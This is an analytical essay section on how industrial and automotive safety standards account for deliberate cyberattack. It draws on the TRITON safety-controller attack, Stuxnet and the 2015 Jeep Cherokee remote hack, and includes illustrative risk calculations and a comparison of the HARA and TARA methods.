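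Worn-out parts cause only some failures. Others come from mistakes, such as a programming error made years earlier, and the IEC concedes that the probability of these "systematic" failures generally can't be calculated. A company can still claim the target figure if it has met all the standard's requirements, including measures to avoid and control such mistakes. American nuclear analysts left out sabotage mainly because they had no number for it. The IEC had no number for programming mistakes either, but it included them and required good practice against them. The parallel isn't perfect, because an attacker can look for the weakest part of the plant, but it shows that engineers had a way to deal with a cause of failure they couldn't quantify.

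### The shutdown in Saudi Arabia

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the attack for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The attackers first got into the company's office network and spent at least a year there before they reached the safety system. TRITON let them read and replace the programs on the plant's Triconex safety controllers, which were made by Schneider Electric. No company has identified itself as the victim.

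In August 2017, a check on the controllers' code failed. The controllers shut the process down safely, as they would for an internal fault. The company lost production and money, but the plant was not physically damaged.

The staff did not immediately suspect an attack. They naturally looked for a fault first, because almost every earlier failure of a safety controller had been one. The people who normally supported the safety system could not explain the failures, and the company called in security specialists, who found the intruders, only after several failures. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider an attack when dealing with a system fault.

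The attackers' exact aim is uncertain. Dragos considered both a shutdown and physical damage, and thought a shutdown much easier to cause. Almost any visible change to a safety system will make operators doubt it and stop the plant while they investigate. To cause an explosion, attackers need to know which protective action to remove, how to push the process past the point where that action would have stopped it, and whether some other device will still prevent the damage. Dragos doubted that they could learn all this through a network alone. Jeffries and colleagues were more worried. They noted that researchers had confirmed in test environments what TRITON could do, and expected the attackers to try again.

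Dragos also pointed out that a plant can stay safe after its safety system's security is breached, if the system still fails safe. The system did fail safe in this case, but that is only modest reassurance. The engineers had designed the shutdown to respond to faults, and it worked here because the attackers' code failed a check. If the code had passed, the controllers would still have appeared healthy while no longer protecting the plant.

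Jeffries and colleagues also criticised the company for not properly separating the safety system from its other networks, and for poor security practices that left the controllers open to reprogramming. Neither weakness would have affected a calculated SIL, which depends on failures and not on who can reach the equipment.

Investigators suspected a state from the start, because the malware was expensive to develop and offered no obvious way to make money. In 2018 the security company Mandiant concluded with high confidence that a Russian scientific research institute had built it. The US Treasury blamed the same institute in October 2020 and imposed sanctions on it. In March 2022 the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment accusing Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, of designing and deploying the malware.

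Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered seven years before TRITON, showed that attackers could reach plants with no outside connection. It spread on removable drives, which let it cross the air gap around an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and it became destructive only when it detected the specific equipment it was designed to attack. Jeffries and colleagues cite reports that it damaged the enrichment programme by changing the code in the centrifuges' controllers. According to the usual account, someone with permission to be on the site picked up an infected USB stick and plugged it in, so nobody seems to have broken in.

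### What an attack does to the numbers

An illustrative calculation shows how much a successful attack could matter. Suppose a plant has 0.1 dangerous upsets a year, or one every ten years, and its safety system fails on one demand in 1,000. An accident happens only when an upset and a failure coincide, so the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year, or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that once in every 1,000 plant-years, an attacker both causes an upset and disables the safety system. These attacks add 0.001 accidents a year, and the total becomes

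0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 per year, or about one in 900 years.

That is eleven times the original figure. The safety system reduces the accident rate so much because its failures rarely coincide with process upsets by chance, but an attacker can deliberately make the two coincide.

Making this plant's safety system ten times as reliable would cut the total risk only from 0.0011 to 0.00101, or by about 8%, while halving the rate of successful attacks would cut it by 45%. For attacks to add less than a tenth to the original risk, they would have to succeed less than once in 100,000 plant-years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the rate, for the same reasons as with reactors, but an engineer who leaves out attack is in effect assuming a rate about that low.

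The result also depends on whether the attacker causes an upset. Suppose the attacker only disables the safety system, and staff discover this at the next yearly test, six months later on average. The chance of an upset in those six months is about 5%. One such attack per 1,000 plant-years therefore adds 0.00005 accidents a year, and the total rises by half instead of elevenfold.

Ladkin's three routes from intrusion to harm, described earlier, help sort out these possibilities. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, he applies them to a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. An intruder can overheat the reactor by letting in too much material, overheat it so often that it wears out early, or suppress the temperature readings so that the safety system doesn't act.

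An attacker can make accidents much more likely by causing frequent upsets, even without touching the safety system. Suppose the safety system in the earlier calculation fails only because of hidden faults, and staff check for these once a year. A failure probability of one in 1,000 then means that a dangerous fault appears about once in 500 years and stays hidden for six months on average. With one upset every ten years, staff usually find the fault before the plant needs the safety system. If an attacker causes an upset every day, almost every such fault will lead to an accident within a day. The accident rate rises twentyfold, to one in 500 years, for as long as the interference lasts.

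### Why three processors are no better than one

A Triconex controller has three processors, which all run the same logic and vote on each output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This works well against random faults, but an intruder can defeat all three processors at once, as with the reactor pumps in the previous section. If an attacker has replaced the program that all three run, they will reach the same wrong answer and the vote will not detect the error. Adding more processors with the same program would not help.

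The redundancy helped in Saudi Arabia, but more or less by accident. Mandiant reported in December 2017 that the failed check had compared the application code in the redundant processors. The attackers had apparently left the three processors inconsistent, and a more careful change to all three might have passed the check.

A better defence is a barrier that works differently and has no network connection. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protection such as pressure relief valves, and dikes to contain spills. They also mention safety logic built from relays, which are harder to attack over a network than a programmable computer. Suppose the plant in the calculation adds a mechanical relief valve that can handle the upset alone and fails one time in 100. The valve reduces both the accidental and malicious parts of the total, which falls from 0.0011 to 0.000011 a year, or about once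 in 90,000 years. However, a plant can't always vent a toxic gas safely, and someone on site could still sabotage the valve.

Several recent attackers have interfered with ordinary controls, sometimes with little apparent skill. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing water for about four hours. In October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned of activists who had tampered with the water pressure at one facility and the temperature and humidity in a farm's grain-drying silo. The centre said the silo could have become unsafe if nobody had noticed in time. In late December, attackers struck a large heat and power plant in Poland and about 30 wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, the country's incident response team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers had intended to cause destruction but had not interrupted the supply of heat or electricity.

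These incidents make it hard to argue that attacks on industrial plants are not "reasonably foreseeable", which is the test in IEC 61508, although they don't provide a frequency for the calculation.

### From "not covered" to "should" and "shall"

The scope clause of the first edition of IEC 61508 (1998) excluded precautions against "unauthorized persons" damaging or otherwise adversely affecting the functional safety of the system. A company could therefore have followed the whole standard without considering who might be able to reprogram its safety controllers.

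In the 2010 edition, the IEC required analysts to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" when they look for hazards. The next item in the list repeats the 1998 exclusion almost word for word. The two items are compatible, because analysts can consider what an intruder might do and leave the precautions to another standard. But a reader could easily take in only one of the two items.

The standard's detailed clauses, which Ladkin collects, also require less than its scope suggests. Analysts "shall" determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent action. If they find that an attack is reasonably foreseeable, a security threat analysis "should" follow, and if that identifies threats, so "should" a vulnerability analysis. In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can conclude that sabotage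 is foreseeable, do nothing further about it and still conform to the standard.

The parts of IEC 61508 on hardware and software add very little on security. Ladkin found no clause about it in the hardware part. In the software part, the IEC requires the supplier's safety manual to describe any security measures that "may have been implemented", so a supplier that has implemented none has nothing to report.

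The IEC has a more specific standard for process plants, IEC 61511, and its 2016 edition is much firmer. It requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessment must describe the equipment, the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures against them. It must also consider each stage of the system's life, from design to maintenance. Another clause requires the design to provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks found. The IEC published these requirements the year before the TRITON attack. IEC (2026) still includes the 2016 text, with a 2017 amendment, in its current set.

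The change from "should" to "shall" lets an assessor fail a plant that has no security assessment. It is harder to judge whether an assessment is good enough, because the IEC doesn't say how much resilience is "necessary" and asks for a likelihood that may be little more than a guess.

Ladkin thought the requirements inadequate. For example, IEC 61511 requires control over access to sensitive systems but gives no guidance on who should have it. He asked whether a plant's security guards should, since the company already trusts them with its physical security. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other, but when one is typing at a keyboard, the other can't necessarily see what they're doing.

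Ladkin also compared the two standards with weaknesses that Chatham House, a British policy institute, had reported at nuclear plants in 2015. These included staff charging their phones from control room computers, factory-set passwords that had never been changed, and undocumented internet connections. He says the measures required by the standards would not eliminate any of these weaknesses, but leaves the detailed check to the reader "as an exercise". His claim may be slightly too strong, since the access controls in IEC 61511 should at least reduce some of them. An example in the accompanying guidance goes further by including virus checks and allowing no outside connections, but companies don't have to follow it.

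### Who knows enough to assess the risk

A note in IEC 61511 says that the owner or operator of a plant, not the supplier, typically has the information needed for a security risk assessment. The duty to carry it out can therefore fall on the owner. This makes sense for much of the work, because Schneider Electric sells the same controllers to plants in many industries and can't know how each customer has connected them, who holds the keys to the cabinet or what would happen if a particular valve stayed open. The OPC Foundation takes a similar position in its specification for safety messages.

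However, the owner doesn't know everything either. Jeffries and colleagues report that TRITON exploited a previously unknown weakness in the controllers' built-in software. Dragos had said in its early analysis that the malware used no inherent vulnerability, so even security companies took time to work this out. An owner could have recognised that the network was badly separated, but could hardly have listed a flaw that the manufacturer had not found. The owner therefore needs the supplier's knowledge of the product, and the supplier needs owners to report attacks. If a safety case relies on the supplier's certificate for the controller and on the owner's assessment for everything else, somebody has to check that together they cover the whole system.

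The IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), part of the IEC 62443 series, gives owners a method for setting security requirements. Owners divide the plant's systems into zones and the connections between them, called conduits. A safety system might be one zone and the office network another. Owners then assess the risk to each zone and conduit, set a target security level and document the resulting requirements.

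Security levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) both run from 1 to 4, but they measure different things. A SIL 3 system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, whereas a zone at security level 3 should resist deliberate attackers with moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems. A security level is therefore more like the nuclear industry's design basis threat than a failure rate, and nobody can multiply it by the number of upsets a year to get an accident rate.

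Even a standard about attacks can leave some out. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification on the security of machines' safety controls, concentrates on "intentional malicious actions" but excludes deliberate changes to the hardware, such as rewiring a machine or swapping its components. The FAA's proposed rule for aircraft separates hacking from physical sabotage in much the same way.

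### The security perimeter in TR 63069

TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), bases its assumption of effective security, discussed in the first section, on the idea of a "security environment". Shortly before publication, Ladkin quoted the definition as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". The countermeasures include measures that protect the perimeter, measures that govern how units inside interact, and measures on the units themselves. Inside this environment, safety engineers analyse risk as if security were assured.

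Assuming that the perimeter keeps intruders out makes the work manageable, because a safety engineer can calculate how often a valve sticks without considering every possible intruder. That assumption was often reasonable at old plants that had a fence and no outside connections.

Ladkin objected partly to the wording, because the report defines the environment as a collection of countermeasures, and a collection has no perimeter. His more important objection was that the report did not require anyone to check whether the security assessment was complete before the safety engineers relied on it. He preferred the approach of ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, which lists the threats and attackers that the protection is meant to deal with. A safety engineer can see what is missing from such a list, but not from the phrase "all relevant countermeasures".

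Martyn Thomas replied to Ladkin that the definition describes an environment with no security vulnerabilities that could affect safety. He said that he would like such an environment, but that the definition did not help anyone build one or prove that they had. Both men repeated their criticisms at a conference the next year. In *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, Ladkin (2020) called the notion "overly-strong". In *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2020) called the report a misleading guide to what safety-critical systems need.

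At the Saudi plant, an engineer who relied on an effective perimeter would have been wrong once the attackers had reached the safety system, and could not have found this out from the safety analysis. Somebody has to keep checking the assumption while the plant runs, even if it is written into a definition. The IEC report does have a chapter on responding to incidents.

Ladkin also wanted a place where engineers must compare safety and security requirements and resolve the contradictions. He gave the example of an airport terminal with vending machines. An engineer who wants the machines available as much as possible will ask for the terminal to stay open all night, while a security engineer will want it open only when guards are on duty. Ladkin thought engineers could not settle such conflicts if they kept the two analyses completely separate. The published report has a passage on "trade-off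 analysis", but it is less than a page long.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

The IEC has been working on a third edition of its general standard, but the new edition will add little on deliberate attack. In 2022, a member of the German committee warned the safety engineers' mailing list that many people would be unhappy with the draft's treatment of cybersecurity, which was "essentially completely left out" (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*).

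The IEC's next draft, the draft for vote (2025), was somewhat clearer. It still required analysts to consider malevolent action when they looked for hazards, and it kept the old exclusion of precautions against unauthorised people. It added that if a security assessment identifies a reasonably foreseeable risk, protective measures are "essential" throughout the system's life. It referred readers to IEC 62443 for the requirements and to TR 63069 for coordination, despite the criticism of TR 63069.

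The IEC's scope for the final text (2026) confirms the division by stating that, apart from requirements in the hazard and risk analysis, the IEC 61508 series "does not itself provide normative requirements for malevolent action". The final vote closed on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, an industry group that contributes to the work, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

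It is reasonable for a general safety standard not to duplicate a whole series on security, partly because attack methods change faster than standards do. The third edition of IEC 61508 comes about 17 years after the second. But the 2025 draft suggests that companies can use a safety case to demonstrate conformity, by arguing that a system meets all the relevant requirements of the standard. Those requirements cover little about attackers beyond the hazard analysis, so a company could write a complete safety case of this kind for a controller that an intruder can reprogram.

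## Cars: the 2015 Jeep Cherokee hack

Much of what the TRITON attackers learned about the Saudi company's network would have been useless at another plant. But a carmaker sells hundreds of thousands of vehicles with the same electronics and software, so someone who finds a way into one may be able to get into the rest.

### The experiments of 2010 and 2011

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, which control the engine, brakes, locks, radio and so on. They exchange messages over shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN), and in general any computer on the network can send messages to any other. This lets a car turn up the radio as it speeds up, or tighten the seat belts just before a crash. It also means the brakes may respond to a false message from the radio.

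In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected to the internal network of an ordinary saloon and sent it false messages. They could change the speedometer reading, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker who could get that close to a car could cut the brake lines instead.

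The team thought the criticism was fair and spent the next year looking for ways to break in from outside. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) describes four that worked. The team infected the diagnostic device that mechanics plug into cars, put a doctored song on a CD, exploited the Bluetooth connection for hands-free calls, and telephoned the car's built-in cellular unit and played it a recording. Each attack gave them control of the car's other computers.

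Without access to the driver's phone, an attacker using Bluetooth had to guess a code, which took about ten hours on average with the car running. That makes the method a poor way to attack a particular person. But if a thousand such cars leave a parking garage in a day, an attacker who tries them all at once can expect to get into at least one within a minute.

In another test, the team took control of two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command, which for safety only made their audio systems chime. Checkoway and colleagues imagined someone disabling the brakes of many cars at speed, but called such threats "highly speculative". They thought theft and eavesdropping were more realistic, and demonstrated both on their own car.

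They also asked why carmakers had not taken well-known precautions. One reason was that nobody had attacked cars in this way, so manufacturers had not needed to anticipate it. Another was that carmakers bought software as they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and accepting the finished product, often without seeing the source code. Almost all the flaws were where one organisation's code met another's. For example, a supplier's modem accepted messages of up to 1,024 bytes, while the code that received them was written for about 100 at most. Each supplier could have tested its own part thoroughly without finding the problem.

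The team did not publicly name the car, a General Motors model with the company's OnStar communication system. UW CSE (2015), the University of Washington's computer science department, relayed a *Wired* report that GM took five years to fix the millions of vehicles affected. According to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*, GM and the carrier Verizon tried in 2011 to stop OnStar units from connecting to anything except GM's own servers, but this failed. Softpedia dates the successful update to early 2015, while Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* puts it in late 2014.

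Koscher told reporters that the team had kept quiet because the industry was not ready to fix such flaws quickly. After GM took nearly five years to fix its cars, he came to favour public disclosure.

### Taking over a Jeep from another city

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, then used a grant from the US military research agency DARPA to attack a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. They showed that false messages could also turn the steering wheel, because newer cars could park themselves and so their steering accepted commands from the network. Manufacturers again objected that the researchers had connected directly to the cars. Toyota said that the industry focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the car, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure."

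The two men then compared the electronics of many models to find a good candidate for a wireless attack. They chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because its radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks and because computers could control many of its functions. It was also within their budget.

Valasek and Miller (2015) describe in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* how they broke into the Jeep through its radio. The radio had a cellular connection through the carrier Sprint and accepted commands without a password from any other device on Sprint's network, so Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could reach a Jeep in St. Louis. The radio's main processor could not send messages to the brakes itself, because a separate chip handled the internal networks, but the researchers found that they could replace that chip's software remotely.

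The researchers could then track the Jeep, change the fan speed and radio volume, work the locks and turn signals, stop the engine, disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel. The last three worked only at low speed because they depended on commands meant for mechanics, which most of the car's computers ignore above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. In a test drive that *Wired* described in July 2015, the researchers cut the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch beside the highway, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

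The Jeep resisted one simple attack. When the researchers sent false orders to brake, the brake computer detected the conflict with genuine messages from the collision prevention system and switched that system off. The Prius had acted on whichever message came more often. But the researchers found a way around this kind of check by first silencing the computer that sent the genuine messages. As at the Saudi plant, a precaution suited to faults stopped a crude attack but would probably not have stopped a more careful one.

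The researchers also scanned Sprint's network for other vehicles that would respond. They found 2,695, with 21 duplicates. They used the number of duplicates to estimate that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, since few repeats in a sample suggest a large population. The estimate turned out to be too low. They also pointed out that someone could write a program that spread from car to car by itself, and begged readers not to.

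### The recall

FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, gave its account in a chronology for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The company had known of a potential weakness since January 2014, when an outside firm tested the radios and found a communications port that had been left open by mistake. The supplier started work on a fix immediately, and new cars began to get it in July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited another year. By then Miller and Valasek had told the company that they would present their findings at conferences in August 2015.

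FCA US at first planned to offer the update as a product improvement. On 21 July, the day *Wired* published its article, NHTSA asked the company to conduct a safety recall instead. Two days later an internal committee decided that the weakness was not a "defect" under US law but agreed to the recall as a precaution.

The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). The standard form has a field for the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect. FCA US entered 0 in its July 2015 version of the report, and by 2017 the figure was 1%. The company denied that there was any defect, which may explain these answers. The field suits a problem like a few badly made bolts in a batch, but not a software flaw, which is present in every car with the same software.

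Sprint had blocked the long-range route nationwide by 23 July, without owners having to do anything. Updating the cars took much longer, although FCA US mailed owners the update on USB sticks. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), about three quarters of the cars had been repaired by April 2016, and almost 99% by July 2017. FCA US said that, in the meantime, an attacker would have had to be within about 30 metres, and that only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi service were exposed.

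NHTSA also investigated whether the remedy worked and whether the supplier, Harman, had sold similar units to other companies. CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reports that Harman's units for Audi and Bentley had different hardware and software and did not share the flaws. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2016, concluding in its *ODI Resume* (2016) that the remedies appeared to have eliminated the weaknesses that threatened control of the car. It had examined 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of which it received after the *Wired* article. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, and none was a confirmed attack.

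### What the safety argument had missed

Carmakers' main standard for functional safety is ISO 26262. Hänninen and colleagues observed that it did not mention security, which was true of the 2011 edition, in force when Chrysler built these cars. Under this standard, engineers list the hazards that malfunctions could cause, rate them, and argue in a safety case that they have reduced the risk enough. FCA US does not mention the standard in its chronology, so it is unclear how closely the company followed it. But a safety case could have met every requirement of the 2011 edition without covering Miller and Valasek's attack.

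Any competent engineer would already have listed the hazards that the attack produced: an engine that stops, brakes that don't work and a steering wheel that turns by itself. The list lacked a cause, a person who sends the car a command. The researchers disabled the brakes with a function that mechanics use to bleed them. The brake computer carried out a valid command, so no part had failed.

Adding this cause to the list is not enough, because it behaves differently from the others. Engineers usually express the reliability of a car's electronics as each vehicle's failures per hour of driving, which works well when cars fail independently. The following calculation uses invented figures to show what happens when they don't.

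Suppose that 1.4 million cars each spend 400 hours a year on the road, and that the electronics controlling the brakes fail dangerously once in 100 million hours. The number of cars whose brakes fail each year is then

1,400,000 × 400 ÷ 100,000,000 = 5.6.

If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 in any one year is less than one in a million.

Now suppose that an attacker can disable the brakes of every car that is moving at a given moment. On average that is about 64,000 cars, since each is on the road for 400 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If such an attack happens once in 11,400 years, it adds

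64,000 ÷ 11,400 = 5.6 failures a year,

as many as the ordinary faults cause. The failure rate per vehicle has only doubled, to one in 50 million hours, and an engineer might well accept that. But the added failures would all happen on the same day. There would not be enough ambulances or hospital beds, so the harm per crash would be greater too. An attacker could also make things worse by choosing the rush hour. The Jeep's brakes could be disabled only at low speed, so the real flaw was less dangerous than this one, but the same reasoning applies to any flaw that a whole fleet shares.

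Programming errors can also affect every car of a model, and ISO 26262 covers those. But cars usually meet the conditions that trigger an error at different times, so the manufacturer can recall the remaining cars after the first few complaints. An attacker who has prepared in secret can strike all the cars before anyone complains.

Manufacturers can limit the damage from an attack by making their cars less alike, or at least by isolating critical systems. Audi told NHTSA that its cars had a gateway between the online services and the vehicle systems. Having so many identical cars on one network also helped, because Sprint could protect nearly all of them with a single network change.

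### How much the sceptics got right

FCA US argued in its recall report that exploiting the flaws had required "extensive technical knowledge", physical access to one of the vehicles and a long time to write the code. The company also knew of no unauthorised remote access to any of its vehicles outside research, although the recalled cars had been on the road for up to three years.

The first argument is accurate. IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a warning from the FBI's internet crime centre, says the study took several months, and Valasek and Miller described their paper as the culmination of three years of research. But the argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of that work has to be done only once. The researchers needed their own Jeep to study, but could then have attacked other people's Jeeps remotely. An attack that takes years to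 develop can be worth the effort if it also works on a million other cars.

For the same reason, the old objection that a murderer could more easily cut the brake lines applies only to a hacker who wants to kill one particular driver, since nobody could cut the brake lines of 64,000 moving cars.

The absence of known attacks is better evidence, but its strength depends on what is being estimated. Suppose an average of 700,000 of these cars were in use over the three years, for 400 hours a year each. That is 840 million hours without a known attack. By the rule of three used earlier for reactors, an engineer who treated those hours as independent could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 280 million hours. That is a very low rate, but an attack on the whole fleet is one event, and for that the record is only three years long. The same rule then gives an upper limit of one attack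 a year, which is hardly reassuring.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about motives. Thieves want cars in working order, and most criminals would probably not profit from mass crashes. This leaves hostile states, terrorists and perhaps extortionists, whose intentions a carmaker has little means of judging. CERT, a centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, also noted that Fiat Chrysler's safety systems mitigated this type of attack but did not completely prevent it. On the evidence of 2015, it was reasonable to think that a mass attack was unlikely in any given year, but not to leave the possibility out of the safety argument, especially since closing the port was cheap.

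### Later findings

Researchers have since found many ways to attack cars without touching the radio, because drivers now control some functions through phone apps and manufacturers' servers. In October 2026 the University of Gothenburg announced that security gaps had moved from the car's own computers to such apps and cloud services (Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*). This may overstate the shift, because McRae (2026) reports in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that more than a third of vulnerabilities come from external apps, websites and cloud services, so most may still lie elsewhere.

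A manufacturer's server can be a more attractive target than any car. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* described flaws that had let outsiders remotely unlock and start the connected cars of two large manufacturers. The flaws, since repaired, included passwords written into the software and a login check that intruders could bypass. tportal's *Stručnjaci uspjeli daljinski otključati i pokrenuti automobile dvaju velikih proizvođača* (2026), a Croatian report of what seems to be the same discovery, adds that an intruder could locate the cars and could do so from another country. Unlocking a parked car mainly risks theft, and is much less dangerous than disabling the brakes of a moving one. But these flaws affected every connected car the two companies had sold, whereas the Jeep flaw affected certain models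 with certain radios.

The manufacturer may also be a threat. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong. It found that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network, for updates and diagnostics, and so could in theory stop the bus. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused this access. The access still matters for a safety case, because it could be misused by the company, a government that can give it orders, a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into its servers. Ordinary failure analysis would treat the connection as a convenience for maintenance.

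Short-range attacks also continue. In July 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a way to unlock the doors of models from Honda, Toyota, Jeep and other brands. *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking* (Cawley, 2026) gave a slightly higher number. The attacker has to be nearby, so this resembles the 2011 parking garage case more than the 2015 Jeep hack.

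No deliberate remote attack on a car has yet been publicly confirmed to have injured anyone. The best official evidence is NHTSA's review of the recalled Fiat Chrysler vehicles, which found no crashes or injuries, but it covers only one company's cars and ended in January 2016. An isolated attack could also escape notice, since a crash investigator who finds no broken part may blame the driver. An attack on thousands of cars at once would be much harder to miss, so the lack of any such report is good evidence that none has happened.

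## Cars: two standards for one vehicle

Since the Jeep recall, carmakers have gained a standard for attacks alongside ISO 26262, their standard for malfunctions. The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, mentions security, which the first did not. In August 2021, ISO and SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers, published ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity. A company that follows both standards analyzes the risks of the same brakes twice, often with separate teams, and writes both a safety case and a "cybersecurity case".

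The standards divide the work by cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on management, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. An annex assigns random and systematic faults to functional safety, and "malicious intent external to the E/E system" (E/E means electrical and electronic) to cybersecurity. ISO/SAE (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risks from a vehicle's first concept to its decommissioning. These risks include injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. A car that brakes hard for no reason is dangerous whether the cause is a fault or an intruder, so the safety and cybersecurity teams both have to analyse that event.

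### Rating a malfunction

In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers list the ways a function such as braking could malfunction, and the driving situations in which each malfunction could hurt someone. They give each combination three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure is how often a car is in the driving situation. E2 means less than 1% of driving time, and E4, the highest rating, more than 10%.
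- Controllability is how easily the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm. It runs from C0, which people can generally manage, to C3, where more than one driver in ten would fail.

Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. ISO gives the levels in a table, but when no rating is zero, you can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, the company's normal quality management is enough.

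Suppose a fault makes a car brake at full force on a busy motorway, with another car close behind. People could die (S3), drivers spend a lot of time in such traffic (E4), and the driver behind probably can't stop in time (C3). The three numbers add up to 10, which means level D. Now suppose the same fault occurs on ice and sends the car off the road. Severity and controllability are the same, but in this market cars spend less than 1% of their time on ice (E2), so the total is 8, which means level B.

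The engineers then set a safety goal, such as preventing unintended hard braking, and give it the highest level that any of the situations requires, which here is D. Among other things, level D sets a target that random hardware failures should violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation, compared with once in 10 million at level B.

### Rating an attack

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts from the things an attacker might tamper with. ISO/SAE divides it into seven steps and uses unintended braking as an example in several of them.

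1. Analysts identify an asset and the harm that would follow if someone compromised it. In the example, the asset is the messages to the braking function, and the harm is a rear-end collision after full braking at high speed.
2. They describe a threat scenario, in which someone sends forged messages to the computer that controls the brakes.
3. They rate the impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.
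4. They look for attack paths. In the example, an attacker breaks into the car's cellular unit, uses it to take over the gateway between the car's internal networks, and makes the gateway forward false braking requests.
5. They rate how feasible each path is, from high to very low, according to the effort it takes.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for instance through insurance) or retain it.

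Analysts often rate feasibility by giving an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scored an attack on the brake controller of an experimental car. The attack took up to a week (1 point) and required sensitive knowledge of the system (7) and an expert (6), but access was easy (1) and the equipment was standard (0). The total of 15 meant medium feasibility, which covers 14 to 19 points on the paper's scale, where a higher total means a harder attack. Each company chooses its own way of calculating the risk value, but a severe impact and medium feasibility might well give a 4.

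The points measure how much effort an attack takes, not how often anyone will try one, so nobody can convert a risk value into accidents per year. The same is true of a security level under IEC 62443.

### Waiting for ice

For full-force braking, the lower rating for rare situations makes no difference, because ordinary traffic already leads to level D. It matters when only the rare situation is dangerous. Electric cars use their motors to slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Suppose unintended slowing of this kind is harmless on a dry road but makes the car skid on ice. The only dangerous situation is then rated S3, E2 and C3, so the safety goal gets level B.

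Treating ice as rare is reasonable for faults. If the fault occurs once in 10 million hours and the car is on ice for one hour in 200, the fault will occur on ice only once in two billion hours. But an intruder can wait for ice, perhaps by reading the car's thermometer and location. If attacks also occur once in 10 million hours, they can all happen on ice and will then cause 200 times as many skids as the faults do. For attacks, the engineers should therefore treat ice as common and rate it E4, which raises the level from B to D.

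*PAS 11281:2018*, the British Standards Institution's code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected cars, makes a similar point. Security problems typically change the likelihood of existing hazards rather than create new ones, and they can make plausible a hazard that engineers had "deemed incredible". ISO 26262 puts situations considered incredible in class E0, for which engineers need not set an integrity level, even though an attacker may be able to cause such a situation quite easily.

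Attackers can also undermine the controllability rating. A HARA normally considers one malfunction at a time, because unrelated faults seldom occur together, but an attacker can cause several at once. Most drivers might cope with a sudden loss of engine power, but fewer would if the attacker also switched off the headlights and turned the radio up to full volume.

Raising the level to D would not solve the problem alone. The level determines how carefully engineers guard against faults, and a controller developed to level D will still carry out a forged command if it cannot detect the forgery. Some level D measures may help, such as an independent check on how hard the car is braking. But the more direct remedy is to make sure the security team knows about the skid on ice and treats its impact as severe.

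A TARA can capture this. It has no exposure rating, and analysts usually convert severity directly, so S3 becomes "severe". However, ISO/SAE requires them to derive the safety impact from a clause of ISO 26262 that covers exposure and controllability as well as severity, and allows them to reuse the safety team's evaluation. Security analysts will get the right answer if they reuse the severity rating, but not if they reuse the finished level B, which was lowered for reasons that don't apply to attackers.

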